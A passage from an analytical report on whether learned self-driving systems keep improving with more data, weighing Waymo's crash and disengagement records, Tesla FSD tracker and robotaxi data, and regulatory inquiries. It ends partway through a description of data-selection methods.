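Holtz and colleagues' result supports the second explanation, but none of these studies separated all four. The experiments do show that a closed-loop plateau can depend on the model and the test as well as on the data. A developer who keeps one design and only adds data may well see an S-curve, as Seltz-Axmacher expected. But changing the design can move the plateau, so such a curve does not show the limit of supervised learning as a whole.

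### Rare and dangerous situations

A model's average results can improve while it still performs poorly at the moments that matter most. Jeon and colleagues looked for this by training small classifiers to read a model's predictions of where nearby vehicles would go from its internal values. As the training data grew, the imitation model became better at disregarding distant vehicles, but it did not become equally good at picking out the one about to come dangerously close. Before collisions, a clear signal for the other vehicle appeared only in about the last second, too late for the car to avoid the crash.

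When the researchers also removed other vehicles from the simulated scenes, the models left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. They had partly learned to use surrounding traffic as a cue for where to drive, and more training data reduced this dependence without removing it. When the researchers instead corrected a model's internal prediction of another vehicle, the model often switched to a safer plan, so the weakness was in recognizing danger in time.

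None of these studies measured how the failure rate in rare situations falls over many orders of magnitude of data. Zheng and colleagues came closest, by adding training examples of two uncommon types of scenario, each initially well under 1% of the data. With about four times as many examples, path errors in those scenarios fell by 23% and 33%, which corresponds to exponents of roughly 0.2 and 0.27. But a fourfold range is too narrow to show whether errors would eventually level off, and the study again measured path errors rather than failures.

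A direct experiment would train the same model on data sets ranging from, say, 10,000 to 10 million miles, and have each version drive through the same large collection of rare scenes. At the 0.03% rate Xu and colleagues found in Waymo's logs, the smallest set would contain about 3 miles of long-tail driving and the largest about 3,000. Even the largest set would have few or no examples of many kinds of rare event. The researchers would also need simulations realistic enough that failures in them predict failures on the road.

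## What Waymo's driverless record shows

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles without a driver to show how often they crash. It is harder to tell whether they are still improving. Waymo's total rose from 7 million driverless miles in October 2023 to 271.3 million in June 2026, but a company can add cars and cities just as quickly with software that has stopped improving. Evidence of improvement has to come from the failure rate per mile on roads that stay roughly comparable.

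### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The latest figures on Waymo's safety page run to June 2026 and count every crash, whoever caused it. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. They had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

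The human figure is an estimate, which Waymo builds in four steps:

1. It takes police crash reports and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. It raises the number of injury crashes, because the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that police never hear of 32% of them.
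3. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most.
4. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two human drivers collide after 100 miles each, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles.

The second step multiplies the human rate by almost 1.5. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The third step matters because crash rates differ so much between cities. Waymo (2023) put the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at about three times the national average.

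Streetsblog USA (2026) carries the objection that human driving is far too low a standard, because the human figure includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo agrees that sober drivers would be a useful comparison, but says that nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this explains little of the gap. In an insurance study cited by Waymo, which covered 25 million miles and was led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

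A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger also has nobody inside to be hurt. But airbags go off whether or not the car is empty, and crashes that set one off in any of the vehicles involved were down 82% as well. Waymo still can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers an earlier period of about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies must report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, while people often report nothing, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads by all companies' automated cars, 22% qualified, 64 of which involved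 Waymo's driverless cars.

Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The researchers had to judge which crashes to include, but the two rates would be equal only if they had wrongly left out about 140. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because it counts every Waymo crash that should have been reported but only the human crashes that were, and about half of all crashes go unreported.

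Results varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small because Waymo only began limited operation there in 2024. It has since driven 21 million miles in the city with 11 injury crashes, 84% fewer than its human benchmark. Injury crashes are a different measure from the earlier rate, but the early Austin result is poor evidence that Waymo drives badly in new places.

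The San Francisco result may reflect police records more than driving. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. Waymo gave this as its reason for removing police-reported crashes from its safety page in June 2025. The change also removed a measure on which Waymo looks less impressive, although the numbers stayed in its public data files.

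### Injury crashes as the miles grew

Both comparisons show that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. Finding out whether they are improving requires comparing Waymo with its own past. The first figure in that series, from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles. A later Waymo study, covered by Electrek (2025), found 48 injury crashes in 56.7 million miles. The remaining figures come from four editions of the safety page, with data to September 2025, December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026.

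Each edition gives the average crash rate since the start, which changes slowly because it mixes new driving with all the old. Multiplying that rate by the total miles gives the total number of crashes. Dividing the increase in crashes from one edition to the next by the increase in miles gives the crash rate for the new driving.

| Data up to | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles since the start | Crashes per million added miles |
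|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 | 3 | 0.41 | |
| January 2025 | 56.7 | 48 | 0.85 | |
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 122 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 156 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 183 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The first row's rate is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2. The apparent doubling in the second row therefore does not mean that the cars got worse. Waymo also widened its definition in October 2024 to include injuries of unknown severity, which reclassified eight earlier crashes as injury crashes. The March 2026 figure is slightly too high because that edition added Atlanta's whole record, and without Atlanta it is 0.65.

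After January 2025 the rate fell to about 0.65 and stayed there for more than a year, then dropped to 0.53 in the latest quarter. That quarter had 27 injury crashes, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.77.

These numbers are enough to rule out very fast improvement. Waymo drove most of its first 56.7 million miles in 2024, so the latest quarter came about 21 months later. The table shows how many injury crashes to expect in that quarter's 50.7 million miles under different assumptions.

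| Assumption | Injury crashes expected, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| No improvement on the first 56.7 million miles | 43 |
| Improvement up to early 2025, then none | 33 |
| Miles between crashes double every two years | 23 |
| One nine every two years | 6 |

The actual number was 27. The pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, about one nine of reliability every two years, is far from Waymo's recent record on this measure. A doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, fits that record well, and so does a plateau since early 2025.

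### New cities and easier streets

A fleet's average crash rate can also change when the share of miles it drives in each city changes. Phoenix, where Waymo has one of its lowest injury-crash rates, accounted for 44% of its miles up to September 2025 but only a quarter of its miles since. Los Angeles, where its rate is highest, rose from 20% to 29%. This shift would have raised the average even if the cars drove as before. Comparing each city's rate over time avoids this problem.

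| City | Injury crashes per million miles, to September 2025 | Injury crashes per million miles, October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| San Francisco | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Austin | 0.63 | 0.48 |

If each of these four cities had kept its earlier crash rate, Waymo would have had about 106 injury crashes there in the later period. It had 82, and San Francisco accounts for 17 of the 24 fewer crashes. San Francisco's improvement is larger than chance would usually produce in a single city, but chance is more likely to produce an improvement that large in at least one of four cities.

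The San Francisco improvement may also partly reflect easier streets. Waymo's human benchmark for the city fell from 7.91 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles between the two editions. The benchmark gives more weight to the places where Waymo drives most, so the newer miles were probably on streets where human drivers also crash less. The later edition describes the area as the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes quieter suburbs. If Waymo made no other change to the benchmark, human drivers would have had about 5.6 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where Waymo added miles, 29% fewer than before. Waymo's own rate fell by 45%, so easier streets could explain more than half of the improvement.

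Phoenix is a better test because Waymo has driven there longest, and the crash rate there has hardly changed. But 19 crashes in the later period are too few to distinguish a flat rate from one that is falling slowly.

A company's rules for expansion can also keep progress from showing in its crash rate. Suppose it opens each new area as soon as its cars reach a fixed safety standard there. As the software improves, harder areas qualify, so the service area grows while the average crash rate stays close to the standard. Waymo checks each software release against its own acceptance criteria, but it hasn't published enough detail to show how much this effect has shaped its record.

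### The crashes that remain

In Waymo's data to June 2026, 88 of the 183 injury crashes were rear-end collisions. That is 48% fewer than for human drivers, compared with a 96% reduction for collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to Streetsblog USA, IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so most of the 88 were probably other drivers hitting a Waymo.

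Better driving can prevent some of these crashes, for instance by braking earlier and more gently, but it can't make the driver behind pay attention. If Waymo eliminated every other kind of injury crash and these continued at the same rate, it would average about 3 million miles between injury crashes, only twice the present distance. An S-curve in this measure could therefore come from other people's behaviour, even if the software kept learning.

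The rate of airbag crashes has not improved so far. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* counted 13 such crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco up to December 2024, or 0.30 per million. Over the 130 million miles Waymo has driven in those cities since, the rate was 0.31. This measure has the same weakness as the injury-crash rate, since it includes crashes that set off an airbag only in the other vehicle. Airbags in Waymo's own cars have gone off 0.05 times per million miles.

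Serious crashes suggest the opposite. Waymo's total was three in September 2025 and still three in June 2026, after another 144 million miles. At the old rate, the chance of adding none over that distance would be about 3%. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms the injury. It lists unconfirmed cases as unknown, so the total for recent months may still rise.

In Waymo's scaling study, failures in simulation kept falling as training grew. On the road, driverless miles rose nearly fivefold between January 2025 and June 2026, while the injury-crash rate fell by at most about 40% and the airbag-deployment rate barely changed.

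### Miles between disengagements

California's disengagement reports go back further. Waymo, and before it Google's self-driving car project, filed them for its test cars with safety drivers. Dividing the reported miles by the reported disengagements gives this series, in rounded figures:

| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
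| 2019 | 13,000 |
| 2020 | 30,000 |
| 2021 | 8,000 |
| 2022 | 17,000 |
| 2023 | 17,000 |

Up to 2020 the growth in distance looks exponential, with a doubling about every 13 months. The distance then fell by almost three quarters in one year and was still below its peak in 2023. The last two years on their own look like a plateau. Over the whole period the distance rose about fourteenfold, doubling roughly every two years on average.

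The 2020 peak is based on only 21 disengagements, so the true average could have been anywhere from 20,000 to 48,000 miles between disengagements. Even the low end is far above the 2021 figure, so chance does not explain the drop. A more likely cause is that Waymo expanded testing on San Francisco's crowded streets in 2021, while its reported mileage rose from 0.6 million to 2.3 million.

Waymo's success also distorts the disengagement series. Once its cars could handle an area without a safety driver, much of the driving there moved into the commercial service, which the disengagement reports leave out. The remaining tests with safety drivers involved newer software, newer vehicles and less familiar roads. The series therefore supports steady improvement up to 2020, but its later flatness is weak evidence of how well the driverless service performs.

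### School buses, dark traffic lights and roadworks

Some of Waymo's best-known failures hurt nobody and so don't appear in the crash data. In late 2025, schools in Austin reported that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses that had stopped with their warning lights on. Waymo changed its software in November, but the violations continued, and in December it issued a software recall, which updates the cars without a visit to a workshop.

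Stopped school buses are common on weekday mornings, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the failure. It fits Koopman's argument about a long tail of surprises less well than his doubt that retraining reliably removes unwanted behavior. It also suggests that finding a problem doesn't guarantee fixing it.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 was closer to a true edge case. Many traffic lights went dark at once, and Waymo's cars blocked streets and intersections until the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote human to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that the replies were delayed and cars waited in the road. Waymo responded by giving the cars information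 about power cuts so that they could proceed more readily.

Each car could handle such a situation on its own, but the failure came from thousands of them arising at once. No amount of driving on normal days would have revealed it.

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service because of problems in construction zones. The company had long known that these zones were difficult, since they are among the rare scenes its researchers search for in its driving logs. Waymo's safety page would show little of this problem, because the company has too few freeway miles for a comparison and limits its analysis to surface streets.

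These cases show that Waymo's cars still handle some situations badly. They don't show whether such situations are becoming rarer per mile, because nobody publishes a full count. Companies report crashes to NHTSA, but they usually don't report incidents in which a car blocks an intersection or delays an ambulance without touching anything.

### Remote assistance and mapped areas

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from the cars but do not drive them. Kusano and colleagues define Waymo's driverless miles as those with no human driver, either in the car or remote. Waymo also cites an outside audit that found the programme follows industry best practice.

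Remote assistance probably does little to prevent sudden crashes. If a child runs into the road, the car has to brake before a remote assistant could read and answer a question. The low injury rate therefore comes mostly from the software. Remote assistance can help more when the car is stationary, because a person has time to tell it whether a lane is closed or whether it may pass a parked lorry. Without that help, some of those cars would stay stuck and others might make a bad choice, but the crash data can't be used to estimate how many.

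Even occasional requests for help can become a problem for a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every ten hours. Two people could cover the work. If a power cut makes each car need a minute of help every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 people. Hiring more staff can reduce this risk, but only making the cars need help less often can remove it. Waymo's safety page does not give the number of requests per mile.

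Waymo also limits the conditions its cars drive in. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. A detailed map shows where lanes, kerbs and traffic lights should be, so the software can use more of its processing for whatever is moving or has changed. The map helps least when it is out of date, as in a new construction zone. Waymo can also leave out a neighbourhood, a type of road or a kind of weather until it thinks its cars are ready.

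This makes the record weaker evidence about driving in general. Waymo has shown that software can drive more safely than people across large parts of five metropolitan areas, with human advice available. Its crash rate doesn't show how the same cars would manage on an unmapped mountain road in snow. A proponent of the S-curve view could argue that Waymo avoided part of the long tail instead of learning to handle it. But the avoided part has been shrinking, since Waymo has added cities while its injury-crash rate stayed level or fell.

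### How many miles a fatality rate needs

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage gives little information about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. If automated cars had the same rate, λ, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be

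P = e^(−λn)

The chance that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have no deaths falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of this distance, which it would have passed within weeks at its recent pace. But it does not meet the other condition, that there be no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but RAND's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 435 million in spring 2027 if no other fatal crash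 occurred.

The comparison would still be rough. RAND's rate for human drivers covers all American roads, including freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. The calculation also treats the fleet as a single unchanging driver, while Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

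Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. RAND calculated that estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths at the human rate. Waymo's present fleet would need more than 40 years to drive that far. If its cars are safer than people, deaths will be rarer and the estimate will take even longer. To learn whether the rate was falling, Waymo would need at least two such estimates from different periods.

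## What Tesla's driver-assistance and robotaxi record shows

Tesla has come closest to testing whether data from a large fleet is enough to make learned driving reliable. Its cars drive by camera, without the laser sensors and detailed city maps that Waymo uses. Fortune (2025) reports that an end-to-end network has controlled them on city streets since version 12 of FSD in early 2024, and on highways since the end of September 2024. The customer must watch the road and correct the software's mistakes.

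Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a post by a seller of car accessories, reports that customers had driven 14 billion miles with FSD by August 2026 and were adding about 35 million a day. Tesla has resisted releasing figures on how often drivers take over from each version, so the best public data over time comes from volunteers.

### Miles between takeovers

Tesla drivers who contribute to the FSD Community Tracker website log problems on the car's screen during a trip and upload them later, according to Fortune (2025). The tracker classes a disengagement as critical if the driver took over for safety, for example to avoid an accident or to stop the car running a red light. Taking over because the car chose the wrong lane is non-critical.

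Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the site's data up to June 2026.

| Version | First release | Miles per critical disengagement | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | March 2024 | 177 | 121 | 7.8% | 43% |
| 12.5 | July 2024 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% | 26% |
| 13.2 | December 2024 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 20% |
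| 14.1 | October 2025 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 14.2 | November 2025 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 14.3 | April 2026 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 36% |

The spike at version 14.1 is probably a fluke. Only a small group had early access to it, and Roth attributes the figure to a few unusually clean drives. If the group had driven 28,000 miles with three critical disengagements, the average would have been about 9,300 miles per disengagement, but the true average could have been anywhere from 3,200 to 45,000. One more disengagement would have cut the measured average to 7,000. Roth calls the uncertainty for this version extremely wide, but the code for his chart gives a range of only 9,138 to 9,388 miles, so his error bars are not reliable.

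A similar thing happened on a smaller scale with version 13. Volunteers had driven only 8,000 miles with it when Musk shared its figures in January 2025. Electrek (2025) found that the highway average fell from 723 to 624 miles once that distance had almost doubled. The overall average was then 489 miles, 2.7 times that of version 12.5, but Tesla had promised a five- to sixfold improvement.

Even the steadier figures come from a tiny sample. Electrek noted that in 2024 the tracker held data on 150,000 miles of driving, while Tesla claimed 1.6 billion for the whole fleet, or about one mile in 11,000. The volunteers are also enthusiasts who choose where to switch the system on.

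### A stepped curve

From version 12.3 to version 14.3, miles between critical disengagements grew tenfold in about 25 months. That is one nine of reliability in two years, roughly the pace Karpathy remembers from his time at Tesla. But the growth was uneven. The distance rose by about half from 12.3 to 12.5 and by about half again from 12.5 to 13.2, then almost quadrupled from 13.2 to 14.2, and has barely changed since.

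Roth's monthly figures show the step more clearly. The share of drives with a critical disengagement was 4.1% in February 2024 and 4.3% in October 2025, so the average drive had not improved in 20 months. The share then fell to 0.8% in December, after version 14 reached more cars, but was 1.8% in May 2026. The monthly figures mix old and new versions, which partly hides version 13's gains.

Some steps in the record are inevitable, because customers' cars improve only when Tesla releases new software. Electrek reported that version 14 was the first significant update in a year, during which Tesla had concentrated on its robotaxis. The fleet recorded more driving throughout that year, but any benefit from it reached customers only through new software.

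The size of the last step still suggests that more data was not the only cause. Customers' total mileage grew about sixfold, from 1.6 billion to 10 billion miles, between mid-2024 and spring 2026, while miles between critical disengagements grew tenfold. If mileage were a fair measure of training data and nothing else had changed, the exponent β would be about 1.3. That is better than the favourable case in which every 100 failures add a nine of reliability, and the driving experiments give no reason to expect an exponent that high. Changes in Tesla's models or training methods probably accounted for much of the improvement.

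New software can also make driving worse. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* describes a release that replaced the compiler, the program that translates the network into instructions for the car's computer. The share of drives with any disengagement then doubled, although critical disengagements did not become more common. Roth traces this to build 14.3.2, which brought back needless braking and navigation errors, and he sees signs of recovery in the next build. Build 14.3.2 also began recording the reasons for disengagements in a more structured way, which may have led drivers to log more of them.

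Roth tested whether inexperienced drivers had distorted the results, since Tesla released version 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars with a 30-day free trial. Excluding volunteers with under 50 miles changed no version's share of drives without a critical disengagement by more than half a percentage point. He calls this negligible, which is true for versions 14.2 and 14.3. But for version 14.1, including those volunteers raises the share of drives with a critical disengagement from 0.2% to 0.6%, which is another reason to ignore the spike.

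### METR's estimate

METR used the same tracker in July 2025, three months before version 14, to compare driving with other tasks. It converted distances into the time a human driver would need:

1. Take the average distance between disengagements for each version, leaving out versions with few city or highway miles.
2. Weight city and highway driving equally. If a version goes 100 miles between disengagements in cities and 300 on highways, it has four disengagements in 300 miles of each.
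3. Assume 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. Those 600 miles take 15 hours, so the average time between disengagements is 3.75 hours.
4. Multiply by ln 2, or 0.69, to get the length of drive that the car has an even chance of completing. Here it is 2.6 hours.

METR found that this time grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. Each additional nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings, or about five and a half years at that rate. METR saw no sign that progress was slower than exponential, but called any single series in the study noisy. A preliminary version, *Cross-domain time horizon*, had reported a sixfold improvement in three years, or one doubling every 14 months.

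One reader of that version objected that Tesla was not the leader in self-driving, so its rate of improvement mattered less than Waymo's. The author replied that Waymo published crashes but not disengagements, and that he did not trust claims such as 17,000 miles per disengagement without a precise definition. METR concedes in its final post that Waymo is probably far ahead. Despite breaks in the data, the miles per disengagement in Waymo's California test reports doubled about every two years from 2015 to 2023, not much slower than METR's rate for Tesla.

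Whether METR's trend has held depends on which disengagements are counted. With a doubling every 20 months, the distance between critical disengagements would have risen from 444 miles in version 13.2 to about 770 by the release of version 14.3. It actually rose to 1,750. But METR's method refers to disengagements in general, and on that measure Tesla fell behind the trend. The share of drives with any disengagement rose from 20% to 36%, whereas the trend implied a drop to about 12%.

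Takeovers are also a poor proxy for crashes, and the average can rise simply because drivers come to trust the system. Roth estimates that supervised cars have about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash, but that ratio does not show how many of those disengagements would have ended in a crash if nobody had been watching.

### How far the series has to go

Roth also fitted an exponential to six versions from 2022 onwards and found that the distance doubled every 0.97 years. His chart places version 13.2.9 in mid-2024 instead of May 2025, when it came out, but correcting that date hardly changes the result. The weighting matters more, since the newest point counts for slightly more than all the others together. The fit therefore mostly reflects the jump to version 14. From 2022 to version 13.2.9, the distance grew from 128 to 395 miles, doubling roughly every two years.

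Choosing one rate over the other shifts any forecast by several years. Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that unsupervised driving requires as many miles between critical interventions as human drivers have between collisions. Electrek put that figure at about 700,000 miles. Roth uses an easier target of 48,000 miles, derived from Waymo's disengagement rate when it began removing safety drivers. The table starts from the tracker's average of 1,950 miles for version 14 as a whole.

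| Target in miles | Improvement needed | Years, doubling every 20 months | Years, doubling every 0.97 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 25 times | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| 700,000 | 359 times | 14.1 | 8.2 |

According to Basenor, Tesla claimed in August 2026 that FSD could drive more than 25,000 miles between interventions. That is 13 times the tracker's figure, which covers only critical disengagements. Comparing the two requires knowing which interventions Tesla counts.

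### Collisions with a driver watching

Tesla publishes collision rates for supervised driving and says that FSD has about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Its US average for major collisions is the miles driven by all vehicles divided by the estimated number of vehicles in more serious crashes, based on a federal sample. The average therefore includes old cars without automatic braking.

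Much of that advantage disappears when the comparison is with similar cars. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of the company's own studies, reports a 40% to 69% reduction in major collisions compared with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features on, and a 71% to 90% reduction compared with those without the features. Both comparisons still measure the software together with a supervising driver, who may switch it off when the road gets difficult.

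*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, uses reports to NHTSA to argue that safety is getting worse. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which an airbag deployed with Tesla's driver assistance on rose by 186% on city streets and other non-highway roads, and by 160% on highways. But customers drove about as far with FSD on in the first eight months of 2026 as in all previous years together, and a growing share of those miles was off the highway, where crashes are more frequent. The rise in the number of crashes is therefore weak evidence that the software got worse.

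The public can't check individual cases either. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in federal records, but redactions limit what anyone can learn about the software's role in them.

### The robotaxi service

In a driverless service, customers' corrections no longer affect the record. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin all carried safety monitors at first, and some began running without them on 22 January 2026. By September, its driverless cars operated in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Its robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a person because California's permit rules require one, as Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) explains.

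On 3 September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) counted 970 Tesla robotaxis on the Texas register on 25 October, 463 of them Cybercabs. Not all registered cars are necessarily carrying passengers. The service has also sometimes been slow. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a five-mile trip in Dallas that took a Reuters reporter nearly two hours.

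Tesla's driverless mileage has grown quickly from a small base. It was 380,000 miles in late July, 1 million in early September and 3.1 million by 18 October, with Austin accounting for 68% of the October total. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this may include driving with a monitor on board. At late October's pace, the driverless total would have reached about 6.5 million by then.

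### Robotaxi crashes

Most of the robotaxi crashes reported so far were low-speed contacts. In the first phase, with monitors on board, Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin to NHTSA by January 2026 (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, 2026). Electrek's estimate, cited by Fortune (2026), is one crash per 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. That comparison is too harsh because the robotaxi count includes minor scrapes that human drivers rarely report. Across the 43 reports now on file, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph (UA.News, *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, 2026).

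Of those 43 crashes, 24 involved cars without a monitor. Motorhead points out that these crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But they seem to have become rarer per mile, from one per 50,000 miles (nine in the first 450,000 or so driverless miles) to one per 100,000 (15 in the next 1.5 million). With so few crashes, chance could explain the difference, and an early improvement in a new service would not show which curve it will follow.

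Tesla's safety report claims that robotaxis injured no one in 3.1 million driverless miles, and that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance. According to Tesla Mag, Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. So its count of zero excludes a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and a person went to hospital. Waymo's injury rate includes such crashes.

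Tesla's driverless cars had one injury crash in nearly 2 million miles up to September, according to NHTSA's data counted by Waymo's method. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2.8 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so Tesla's cars may be safer than Waymo's or may crash at up to about four times Waymo's rate. At the rate Tesla estimates for human drivers, there would be about six injury crashes over the same distance. Tesla's lower count is encouraging, but the company keeps these cars off highways and within limited areas.

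Tesla's driverless miles also differ from Waymo's because Tesla lets remote operators drive the cars. Motorhead found five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, three of them after January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Engadget describes an earlier case in which an operator drove a robotaxi over a kerb and into a metal fence. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote person driving. Waymo's definition of a driverless mile excludes remote driving, so treating the two companies' miles as equivalent would make Tesla's software look more capable than it is.

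The Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), but that total combines robotaxi service with testing. Four of the crashes happened in the robotaxi service, all at 5 mph or less, and in two of those another vehicle hit the Cybercab. The other four involved test cars with a person ready to take over, including one at 53 mph in Philadelphia, and Tesla withheld the descriptions as confidential.

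### What regulators are examining

NHTSA has opened two inquiries into the robotaxis. One, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), concerns how Tesla certified a car without manual controls under federal safety standards, and covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency demanded sworn answers by 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). This inquiry is about the vehicle's design, so it provides little evidence of how well the software has learned to drive.

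The other one, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), bears more directly on learned driving. It records a petition to investigate robotaxis that allegedly drove too fast near schools, with three videos as evidence. The agency has not decided whether to grant the petition, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is correct, the problem resembles Waymo's trouble with school buses, because both situations are too common for a shortage of training examples to explain the failure.

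### Is the car's computer too small?

Disappointing results from Tesla could be due to the car's computer rather than the data. A reader raised this objection with Bouchard, pointing to the 16 gigabytes of memory in current cars. The reader expected the next computer, with about nine times as much memory, to provide the real test, and would be surprised if Tesla did not solve the problem on it.

Bouchard had already argued that Tesla could show off better hardware in a few test cars, and she answered that the company presumably had early units of the new computer. She added that ten times more computing usually improves performance less than tenfold, while Tesla might need to make failures 100 to 10,000 times rarer.

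Her point about computing fits a power law with an exponent below 1. At β = 0.5, ten times as much computing would cut failures only to about a third. The fit is weaker if the model's size limits performance, as it partly did in Nvidia's experiment.

Tesla's software versions partly support both sides. In early 2025, version 12.6.4 averaged 209 miles between critical disengagements on the older computer, and version 13.2.9 averaged 395 on the current one. The better hardware may explain some of that difference, but the software and the drivers also differed. Version 14 then multiplied the distance on the current computer, so that computer's 16 gigabytes of memory had not been the limit for version 13.

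Version 15 could provide a better test, since Tesla says it has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier builds. If it brings another large jump on the same roads while the fleet's data grow only modestly, model size was probably a major constraint. A small gain would strengthen Bouchard's case, though the limited memory of current cars could also explain it. To separate the effects of model size and data, Tesla would have to train a small and a large model on the same data, repeat this with several times as much data, and publish how often each model fails.

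## Whether rare cases can be learned without driving for them

Seltz-Axmacher's argument for an S-curve assumes that engineers must find each rare situation on the road and label it, which gets more expensive as the cars improve. But they can instead search existing recordings for the most useful scenes, generate scenes on a computer, let a model learn by trial and error, or start with a model that has already learned about the world from the internet. If these methods work well enough, rarer situations might not be much harder to learn.

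### Choosing the data

Most of a fleet's recordings show ordinary driving that the model already handles well. Engineers can drop near-duplicates and search for unusual scenes, as Tesla does when it requests a particular kind of image from its cars.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out how much such selection could help. They began with a perceptron, a very simple model that divides its inputs into two groups with one straight boundary. Examples far from the boundary are easy and teach the model little, so the procedure removes them:

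1. Train a rough model briefly on all the data.
2. Rank the examples by their distance from that model's boundary.
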